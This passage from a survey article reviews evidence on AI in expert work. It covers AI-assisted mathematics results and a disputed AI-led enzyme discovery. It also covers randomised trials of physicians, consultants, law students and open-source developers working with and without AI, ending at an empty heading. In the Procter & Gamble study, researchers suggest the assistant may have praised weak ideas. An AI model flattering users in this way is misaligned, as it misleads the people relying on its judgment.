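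People supplied much more of the method in the search for unusual elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is defined by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Its rank is roughly the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate the rest. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

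The problem suits automated search because a program can check a proposed curve, and Epoch AI includes it in a collection of open problems chosen for that reason. Quanta's headline presents the race as a sign of AI's current limits. The facts partly support that reading, because AI helped people push a known technique further than before, but whether ranks have any limit is still an open question. The Unique Games proof is good evidence that models' work in mathematics does not always depend on a human technique in this way.

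### A disputed discovery in biology

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026), Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could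 not read them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026).

The two groups may have found the same thing independently, as scientists often do. Anthropic's staff may have directed the agents towards a promising family of enzymes, in which case a person made the most important choice. Information from the Copenhagen conversations could also have reached the search, although Anthropic's statement counts against that. Outsiders would need the prompts, the agents' logs and the dates of each step to choose between these explanations. Without them, the episode is weak evidence about what AI can discover alone, even if the enzyme system turns out to be important.

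A short disclosure can prevent much of this confusion. In November a system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about the power of quantum computers. In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, Turturean (2026) states that he scoped the problem and built the software that coordinated many copies of a non-public Anthropic model. The copies proposed, combined and tested ideas, and supervised one another. The model also wrote the first draft of the paper, which Turturean edited, and an appendix gives a timeline of the discovery. Readers still have to trust this account, but they can see which work it attributes to Turturean and which to the model.

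### Which parts of the work still need experts

For the problems that models have solved, finding the proof no longer seems to require an expert. Anderson (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* that a person now only has to find an open problem that a respected mathematician has written down, give the model a link to it, perhaps add some encouragement, and wait an hour or two. OpenAI's single-prompt results fit this description.

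Some of the hardest results needed more than that. OpenAI says that its result on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis did not come from its standard procedure, and Turturean built special software for the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. The published accounts do not show whether these projects needed expert direction or only more computing power.

Experts also have less to check when a result has a full Lean certificate, because they can concentrate on the formal statement and its definitions. More than half of the results in OpenAI's October release had no complete certificate when it appeared, so people had to check those arguments in the traditional way. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, which opposes an event where participants prompt models to solve open problems, objects that this checking falls on research mathematicians, who get neither pay nor credit for it.

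Models have quickly taken over more of the writing. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in August, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, according to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. By October, AI was writing the papers. Moshkovitz's experience suggests that this was worse for readers, and the paper by Alman and Vassilevska Williams shows how much experts can add by simplifying and explaining.

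People may need such explanations to use the results. In a later update to his post, Aaronson said he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, but expected mathematicians who understood the ideas to find new uses for them. Xie reports an early example, using a lemma from one of OpenAI's papers on circuits to prove a more general theorem. OpenAI plans to fund workshops on understanding major AI results, and STOC, a leading computer science conference, now requires authors to explain their submissions on video. Aaronson acknowledges that people could also leave the understanding to AI. Models already do part of this work. For example, Astra helped Moshkovitz work through the Unique Games paper.

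The strongest remaining case for experts is their choice of problems. Models proved famous conjectures that people had posed, often decades earlier, and had already established as worth solving. In a September post, Tao (2026) compares good open problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by sea. Anyone can invent unlimited questions, such as the value of some very distant digit of pi, but very few lead to new insights, and models are using up the good ones. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls that the hard part of one of his discoveries was sensing that a certain kind of theorem should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to express. Once he had those, the proof followed almost by itself.

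Epoch AI found that models tend to reuse existing ideas in research tasks, which is consistent with this view. The mathematical case reports do not test it, because nearly all of them concern problems that someone had already posed. In a fair test, models and leading mathematicians would propose new problems, and researchers would check years later which ones had proved fruitful.

### How far the results extend

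On these problems, AI has beaten the best results of unaided experts. This is more impressive than beating a hired professional at a routine task, because many of the people who had tried these problems were among the best in the world. It also refutes any general claim that frontier research must depend on experts working without AI.

The results do not carry over to every discipline, mainly because failed attempts do unusually little harm in mathematics. OpenAI's model produced a publishable result on only 9% of the problems it attempted, but its failures harmed nobody, and the release was still one of the most important events in the history of the subject. A doctor whose treatment plans worked 9% of the time would be dangerous, and no proof checker can certify a plan before the patient receives it.

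Mathematics also needs no data from the physical world, whereas a biologist who wants to know what the new enzyme system does has to run experiments, however good the model is. Theoretical physics calculations like those in TheoPhysEval resemble mathematics, which may help explain why models do so well on both. A lawyer or doctor usually has to find out what the problem is and then act on an answer that nobody can fully check in advance.

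## Randomised trials of physicians with and without AI

A randomised trial assigns doctors at random to work with or without AI, so a clear difference in results is unlikely to be due to differences between doctors who like using AI and those who don't. In a crossover trial, each doctor works both with and without AI, so an exceptionally good doctor raises both averages and researchers can detect an effect with fewer participants. But one condition can influence the next. A doctor may learn something from the AI and use it in a later unaided case, or may be tired by the last case. Researchers therefore have some doctors start with AI and others without it.

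Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a trial in rheumatology, the treatment of joint and autoimmune diseases. At seven hospitals, 82 physicians diagnosed difficult cases and then consulted either a certified diagnostic AI system or ordinary search tools. The share of cases in which their first choice was correct rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI, and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary search. Without the search group as a control, the AI would have appeared to add 11 percentage points of accuracy. Its advantage was speed, because doctors took 94 seconds per case with it and 206 seconds with ordinary search.

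A trial that compares physicians with and without AI measures human augmentation, which is whether AI improves physicians' performance. To measure synergy, which is whether physicians with AI outperform both physicians alone and AI alone, researchers need a third arm in which the AI handles the same cases alone and the same markers score its answers. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists comparisons with AI alone among those that medical trials commonly make.

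### An early trial with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial to compare AI alone, physicians alone and physicians using AI. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They earned marks for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each one, and for sensible next steps. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, compared with a median of 76% for physicians who could use it and 74% for those who could not.

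The estimated benefit of access was two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, and that nobody tested why physicians failed to match the model. Prompting is one possible reason. The researchers had carefully refined their instructions for GPT-4 working alone, while the physicians wrote their own, and more than a quarter of them had used such a model at most once.

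The effect of GPT-4 also depended on the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial at the same three institutions, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients instead of diagnosing them, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old.

### Scoring a plan by the harm it could do

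*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) tested a much newer model on questions that general doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The team chose 100 cases from ten specialties and changed details that could identify patients. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of her cancer drug and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 gave a strong answer, which was to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a weak answer, which was to go ahead with the next infusion under extra precautions.

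Such questions have no single correct answer, so the team listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take across the 100 cases. Three members of a panel of 29 board-certified physicians, 23 of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could severely harm the patient, and a 1 means that taking it could cause severe harm. Actions rated in the middle of the scale are uncertain.

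The main measure is a severity-weighted F1 score, which combines two others. Precision is the share of a plan's recommendations that the experts consider appropriate. Recall is the share of all appropriate actions that the plan includes. Both count mild errors once, moderate errors eight times and severe errors 24 times. The F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a patient has had a dangerous reaction to a drug. The appropriate actions are to stop the drug (weight 24), refer the patient to a specialist (weight 8) and order a blood test (weight 1). Plan A stops the drug and orders the test, but omits the referral and adds a needless scan (weight 1). Plan B makes the referral and orders the test, but continues the drug, which counts as both a severe omission and a severely harmful action.

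| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 25/26 = 96% | 9/33 = 27% |
| Recall | 25/33 = 76% | 9/33 = 27% |
| Severity-weighted F1 | 85% | 27% |
| F1 if every action counted equally | 67% | 67% |

Each plan contains two good recommendations, one bad one and one omission, so a simple count scores them equally. The weighted score shows that Plan B is far more dangerous. The team chose the weights because they gave a stable ranking of models, not because they measure suffering, so a severe error is not literally 24 times as bad as a mild one.

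### Generalists with GPT-5.4

For the trial, Wu and colleagues recruited 101 fully qualified American physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions, for a total of 606 plans. In the first condition, physicians could search the internet and use medical reference works but not AI. In the second, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, the strongest model on this test at the time. In the third, they could use anything they liked, including commercial medical AI tools. The order of the conditions varied between physicians.

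Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not. This is the best evidence here that a modern language model helps qualified doctors write better plans. The comparison is between the conditions as assigned, whether or not a physician used the AI in a given case. The lead was larger for plans where physicians actually used AI, but that comparison is less reliable because the physicians who chose to use it may have been more diligent or had easier cases.

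The assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. The models had almost the same instructions as the physicians, so better prompting is a less likely explanation for the gap than in the GPT-4 trial. Many physicians barely used the assistant. Chat records exist for only 72 of the 101 physicians, so the other 29 apparently never sent it a message. Those who did averaged 1.8 exchanges per case. Longer conversations did not lead to better plans, which suggests that telling physicians to chat more would not be enough.

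The records show that physicians often left GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated how the plans would have scored if the physicians had kept everything in them and added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions. These combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice in the same chats, so the physicians and the model must have missed different things.

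This calculation shows that synergy was possible, but not that doctors could easily achieve it. It compares the combined plans with GPT-5.4's answers to the physicians' often brief questions, not with the best AI system given full instructions. The combined plans also include every suggestion, with no judgment about which ones are wrong. This approach works well on this test because most severe errors were omissions, and a longer list avoids more of them. A real patient would have to go through all the extra tests, appointments and treatments on that list.

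It is still unclear why the physicians left out good advice. They may have disagreed with it, overlooked it or thought it too obvious to write down. Many omissions concerned follow-up and advice to the patient. A busy generalist might not consider these part of the answer, although the instructions asked for a complete plan. Doctors who did not write down when the patient should seek emergency care lost marks, even if they would have told the patient.

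Copying the AI's advice without checking it would also be risky. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four medical search tools that base their answers on published sources. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. All the systems did worse when the team added irrelevant details to a case.

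Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. By this measure, even the worst system was safer than leaving the patient untreated, and the best reduced the risk by more than nine-tenths. This matters where patients wait months for a specialist, but less where one is available, because it is then more useful to compare the systems with the specialist's advice. All these percentages are based on the panel's ratings of potential harm, and no patient received the plans.

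### When assisted residents beat unaided experts

The doctors in the NOHARM trial were working outside their specialties, but *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested orthopaedic physicians, who treat bones and joints, on orthopaedic cases. The study's AI system, OrthoPilot, uses a language model that can look up a patient's scans, laboratory results and records, as well as medical guidelines and research.

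Eighty-one physicians worked from the records of 307 past patients at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, on 11 tasks ranging from the first diagnosis through surgical planning to rehabilitation. They worked without AI first, and a month later they did the same cases with access to answers from the AI system OrthoPilot. OrthoPilot alone scored 80.0%.

| Physicians | Unaided | With OrthoPilot | Augmentation | Synergy |
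|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, at least 25 years' experience | 65.4% | 76.0% | +10.6 | −4.0 |
| Specialists, 10–24 years | 59.5% | 74.6% | +15.1 | −5.4 |
| Residents, 1–9 years | 56.2% | 72.7% | +16.5 | −7.3 |

Every group scored higher with OrthoPilot, but would have scored higher still by submitting the system's answers unchanged. Residents with OrthoPilot scored 7.3 points higher than senior surgeons without it.

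However, the residents had not acquired the experts' judgment. They had a good answer to consult, and the study does not show how they would have done if that answer had been badly wrong. Experts still outscored residents when both had AI, although the gap shrank from 9.2 points to 3.3. A hospital choosing between a resident and an expert should compare how each performs with AI, since the expert can use it too.

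The OrthoPilot study did not randomise the order in which physicians worked with and without AI. Every physician saw the cases unaided first, so part of the gain of 10.6 to 16.5 points may have come from remembering cases or from taking a second look. The study had no group that repeated the cases without AI to measure this effect. In the rheumatology trial, physicians with ordinary search tools improved by almost 12 points on their second attempt.

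The developers also designed the scoring for the seven tasks that involved written plans. Their method, ORACLE, turns the reference answer into a list of important points, and language models check how many of them a response covers. Unlike the NOHARM score, it does not deduct marks for unnecessary or harmful suggestions, so a thorough but indiscriminate answer can do well. ORACLE's results agreed closely with how 12 orthopaedic specialists ranked models' answers, but this does not show that it scores a surgeon's brief notes as fairly.

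OrthoPilot had another advantage because its language model was trained on records from Ruijin Hospital, which also supplied the test cases. The patients were different, but the system could still have learned the hospital's usual practices. At 60 other hospitals, it scored about 73% for diagnosis and 79% for written plans, compared with 82% and 85% on the developers' main benchmark. It still outscored three other models there, but no physicians took that test.

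The diagnostic questions are the strongest evidence that the system was better than the physicians, because ORACLE did not score them. OrthoPilot answered 76.4% correctly, while the experts answered 60.9% correctly alone and no group exceeded 68.0% with assistance. The experts therefore improved by less than half as much as they would have by accepting every OrthoPilot diagnosis. As in NOHARM, doctors often did not use the good advice they were given.

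Li and colleagues also ran a better-designed trial with 30 orthopaedic physicians and 1,870 complex cases. They randomly assigned each physician's cases to be done with or without AI in the first round, and at least six weeks later the physician repeated every case under the opposite condition. Accuracy on the first diagnosis rose from 65.7% without AI to 77.8% with it. Fifteen senior surgeons who did not know which surgical plans had AI help rated the assisted plans higher.

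The team counted a case as a full success if all three diagnoses were correct and the surgical plan was good enough to rank in the top quarter of unaided plans. The success rate rose from 16.6% without AI to 27.2% with it. This is much stronger evidence of augmentation than the 81-physician study provided, because neither a second look nor the developers' scoring can easily explain the gain. But the reported comparison does not measure synergy, because it has no AI-alone arm.

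### Advice that doctors change before using

Counting how often doctors accept or reject AI advice can miss part of its effect. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied how doctors respond to advice that is often wrong. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI, which was not a language model, found similar past patients and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them.

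The 228 critical care physicians in this experiment were specialists working in their own field. They made decisions for four to six unusually complex cases, one of them without AI. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible treatment, and the team counted a choice as optimal if it had the highest rating. Chance decided which kind of advice each physician received:

| Advice | Optimal choices |
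|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

If physicians had always followed the single recommendation, only 31.8% of their choices would have been optimal. Physicians using the AI did much better than the AI alone and apparently better than unaided physicians, which would mean positive synergy of about nine points. But the gain over unaided physicians was not statistically significant and could be due to chance. The difference between giving physicians a single recommendation and giving them a list of options to avoid was significant.

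When the advice was poor, the physicians often chose a treatment one step away from it, for example by accepting the amount of fluid but changing the vasopressor. These nearby choices were optimal far more often than choices further from the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". They think that a surprising recommendation made physicians reconsider the case, and a few participants described that effect, including one who felt as if "someone else was watching over me".

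The advice also made some decisions worse. Physicians chose exactly the recommended treatment more often than they would have unaided, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good advice. They seem to have followed some bad recommendations and improved on others.

The result differs from NOHARM and OrthoPilot mainly because the AI was weaker than the physicians. A physician can correct a poor recommendation, but has fewer chances to improve a very good one and more chances to make it worse. The format of the advice may also matter. Physicians made better decisions with a single recommendation than with a choice of options, perhaps because a single recommendation was quicker to understand and left more attention for the patient. Researchers had expected the choice of options to protect physicians' independent thinking.

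### Trials with real patients

The most valuable trials measure what happens to patients, since a better plan on paper may not make a patient healthier. These trials are also the hardest to interpret because, as *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* explains, the outcomes that matter most, such as death, depend on many things besides the AI.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a randomised trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. The 103 clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own but are not physicians. Half had a tool called AI Consult, which checks their notes and warns them about possible mistakes. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). Each officer stayed in one group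 throughout, because an officer who switched groups might have used what they learned from the AI when treating patients without it.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for the different mixes of clinics in the two groups, the team estimated that AI reduced the odds of failure by 23%. The confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not show that patients benefited. It could easily have missed a small benefit, because treatment failure was rare in both groups.

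Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate more often when the officer had AI. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre involved in the trial, announced this finding under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). But the experts were judging written records, and the tool may have improved the notes more than the care. The trial found no clear difference in how officers prescribed antibiotics or treated high blood pressure. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits to clinics in the same network, also found no significant difference in how patients said they were doing.

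The effect may have been small partly because the officers often did not follow the advice. Experts examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged about 92% of them to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice completely in 19.5% of those cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged the officer's decision about whether to follow it to be unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The officers were treating real patients, so low stakes are a less likely explanation for leaving out good advice here than in a written test of doctors.

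Li and colleagues randomly assigned half of 8,240 hospital patients to OrthoPilot-assisted care and the other half to standard care. Over eight months, stays were shorter with OrthoPilot, and 13.06 patients were treated per bed, compared with 11.90 under standard care. Doctors reported less mental effort, and patients were more satisfied with the information they received. The team acknowledge that they have not yet shown lasting benefits to patients' health after discharge.

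### Examining patients and finding the best doctors

In most of the trials, someone had already collected and written down the important facts of each case. Goh and colleagues warn that their cases did not test interviewing patients or gathering information, and that GPT-4's high score did not justify letting it diagnose people without supervision. Wu and colleagues added missing details to some cases to make the questions clear. A doctor in a clinic has to discover such details, and a patient's answers may vary with how they feel about being asked.

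Njeri, a clinical officer in Kenya, for example, told Michigan Public that she heard a whooshing sound while listening to a baby's heart. She credits AI Consult with helping her recognise the possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed, and says she would otherwise have sent the child home. The tool may have supplied the knowledge she needed, but it depended on someone first listening to the baby's heart with a stethoscope and recording the sound. A written test that already described the sound would have overstated what the AI could do without a clinician.

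None of these trials shows how AI compares with the best diagnosticians in a field. NOHARM's participants were generalists answering questions that generalists had found difficult enough to send to a specialist. Specialists wrote the standard for judging the answers, but none completed the cases under the same conditions as the AI. OrthoPilot's experts qualified as experts by years of experience, and a surgeon can practise for 25 years without becoming unusually accurate. The sepsis physicians were specialists, but the researchers did not select them for their results either.

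A trial of top doctors would have to select them by their past accuracy and judge their answers against something better than a panel's opinion. A later biopsy, an operation or the course of the illness can sometimes show which diagnosis was correct. Treatment decisions are harder to judge because nobody can observe how the same patient would have done under a different treatment.

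## Randomised trials in law, consulting and software, and whether the best workers gain

AI can raise a group's average performance without helping its best workers. If the average score in a firm rises by ten points, every employee may have gained ten, or the weaker half may have gained 20 and the stronger half nothing. Only the first result would show that AI helps the people who do the hardest work. Researchers have run randomised trials with consultants, product developers, law students and programmers, and some analysed the results by skill or experience.

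### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Each consultant first did a task without AI, to measure their starting skill. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do a second task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts.

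About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market, in 18 steps from brainstorming to a press release. GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. The other consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed, but details in the notes changed the answer.

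The averages below come from the journal version, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026):

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe task: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand task: coherence, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe task, consultants with GPT-4 did better and faster work. On the brand task, they were right less often but argued more coherently, even when they were wrong. A manager who judged their reports by how well they read would have missed the errors. Training seems to have made the errors more common, though the difference could be due to chance. The 2023 paper reports that training also led consultants to copy more of GPT-4's text, which was associated with higher scores on the shoe task.

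In the experiment's best-known result, consultants with GPT-4 who had scored in the lower half on the first task improved by 43% over their own earlier scores, and those in the upper half by 17%. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the groups, from which many people have concluded that AI mainly helps the weakest. Some consultants in the lower half had done worse than usual on the first task and would have improved on the second without any help, while some in the upper half had been lucky and would have scored lower the second time.

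Two results in the journal version suggest that this effect was large. Consultants who scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second, after adjusting for who had AI. The first task was therefore a weak guide to later performance, although AI itself may have weakened the link. Scores also varied more among consultants who used GPT-4, when they should have varied less if it had made consultants more equal. The standard deviation was 0.45 points without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4 and 0.52 with GPT-4 and training. GPT-4 may have reduced existing differences in skill while adding differences in how well people used it.

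The gain in the upper half is more convincing. Those consultants' high scores on the first task were partly luck, so their scores would have tended to fall on the second. They rose instead, so 17% may understate the gain if graders marked the two tasks equally strictly. However, the upper half of this group is not the top of the profession. BCG hires only about 1% of applicants, but the participants were early in their careers, and roughly half had been at the firm for a year or less. Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that the results may differ for more senior people.

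### Individuals and pairs at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment with more experienced people. In 2024, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, which makes household and personal-care products, spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. They had been with the company for 10 to 12 years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each person to work alone or in a pair, and with or without an assistant based on GPT-4 or, in the last sessions, GPT-4o. Each pair combined a research specialist with someone from the commercial side. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

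| | Quality compared with one person without AI | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | – | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. A gain of 0.37 standard deviations is about 9.6% in the original scores. AI also helped people work outside their specialty. Without AI, researchers proposed technical ideas and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but with AI both groups' proposals had a similar balance of the two.

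The last column is the closest measure of exceptional work in any of these trials. Pairs with AI produced the most top proposals, and clearly more than individuals without AI. They also produced more than pairs without AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance, as could the difference in average quality between the two kinds of pair. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI helps a professional working alone, but weaker evidence that it helps two specialists working together.

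When working alone, staff who regularly developed new products gained 0.43 standard deviations from AI, and staff who rarely did gained 0.32. This reverses the pattern at BCG, but the gap is well within the margin of error. Familiarity with the job was also a poor measure of skill here, because the two groups scored almost the same when they worked alone without AI.

People with AI had better ideas but were worse at choosing among them. Everyone wrote five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. The researchers suggest that the assistant may have praised weak ideas, or that people may have understood ideas less well when they had not come up with them. The better ideas more than made up for the worse choices, but the worse choices are a concern for experts whose main contribution is judgment.

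### Law students with newer models

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues tested two kinds of AI on legal work. OpenAI's o1-preview is an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Vincent is a legal tool that bases its answers on legal sources it looks up. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students at two American universities each did six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent.

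Both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work, and LawNext (2025) reports that they also made it more efficient. The main difference between them was in made-up facts and sources, which appeared in some of the work students did with o1-preview. Students with Vincent made roughly as many errors of this kind as students without AI. Looking up real sources therefore seems to have removed most of the added risk of such errors, at least with the models of late 2024.

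The improvement in quality was new. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier trial with GPT-4, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found large and consistent gains in speed but only slight and uneven gains in quality. Where quality improved, the least skilled students improved the most. This may have been partly because GPT-4's legal analysis was not good enough to help the better students much.

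Neither trial tested experienced lawyers, let alone leading ones. Midwest Frontier AI describes a newer trial that again used about 100 law students. Students are available in large numbers and can all do the same assignment, but they have not yet learned much of what distinguishes a good lawyer from an average one.

*How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, an Insurance Thought Leadership article by one of the *AI-Powered Lawyering* researchers, argues that studies should compare lawyers who use AI with similar lawyers who do not, and that testing AI alone is the wrong benchmark. That comparison is right for a lawyer deciding whether to use a tool, but a client deciding whether to pay for the lawyer's time also needs to know what the tool would have produced alone. The client's decision is not obvious, because the best tool in the Vals AI comparison outscored practising lawyers on four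 of seven tasks.

### Developers who felt faster and were slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that comes closest to testing top experts. METR recruited 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers had worked on them for an average of five years and contributed about 1,500 changes each. Few people could have known this code better, though METR did not pick them for being faster than their peers.

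The researchers randomised tasks instead of people:

1. Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, in pieces of up to about two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with and without AI.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for that task.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, made any changes that a reviewer asked for, and reported the total time.

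Developers defined the tasks before randomisation, so they could not choose easier ones when they had AI. Where AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The raw difference was 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be somewhat harder, so the researchers used the developers' forecasts to correct for this.

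| | Expected or measured effect of AI on time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The developers overestimated how long their work would have taken without AI by about half. A task that needed 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, and a developer who believed that AI had cut the time by 20% would have thought the same task needed 149 minutes by hand. This error helps explain why they kept using AI, since they could have stopped if they had realised it was slowing them down.

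The recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, and checking output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the assistant's suggestions, and most said they often had to make major changes to its code. Some also said AI made the work less tiring, which may be why it felt faster.

With only 16 developers and an interval that starts at 2%, the true slowdown could have been small. Times were self-reported, and programmers who rely heavily on AI may have declined to take part. The projects were also unusually familiar and demanding, and Becker and colleagues stress that AI might well have sped up work on new or unfamiliar code. But the trial gives good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. People can also misjudge in the other direction. At Procter & Gamble,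 those who used AI did better work but were nine percentage points less likely than the others to expect their proposal to rank in the top 10%.

### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, and many had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) estimated in February that AI had reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so these results alone do not establish that AI saved time.

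METR believes these results probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would bar them from using it on half of their tasks. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

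A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, the researchers see a fall from 16 hours to 15.2 and report a saving of 5%.

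METR's lower pay, now $50 an hour, made the problem worse. Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often did something else while an agent worked. METR calls its new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025. But it thinks AI likely speeds these developers up now, based partly on conversations with participants.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and estimates an overall saving of about 6%. Estimates for particular kinds of task and developer ranged from about 5% to 25%. Selection could have hidden a larger saving, because some tasks and people were missing from the data. To see how much this might matter, the author deliberately chose values that favour AI and reached 20%, which is an estimate rather than a measured saving.

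METR's newest figures are self-reported. In its May 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI made them three times as fast at the median and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026). Working three times as fast would cut the time per task by 67%, far more than the 18% measured among the returning developers. Newer tools may explain part of the gap. However, METR's staff, who knew about the earlier mismatch between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in value of any group surveyed.

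If the most enthusiastic users refuse to work without AI, trials will increasingly measure its effect on everyone else. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments that give everyone the same fixed task. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or nothing, which would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer would agree to take part. Unaided performance may also become a less useful baseline, because people who have worked with AI for years may do worse without it than they did before they started using it.

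### No trial measured AI alone

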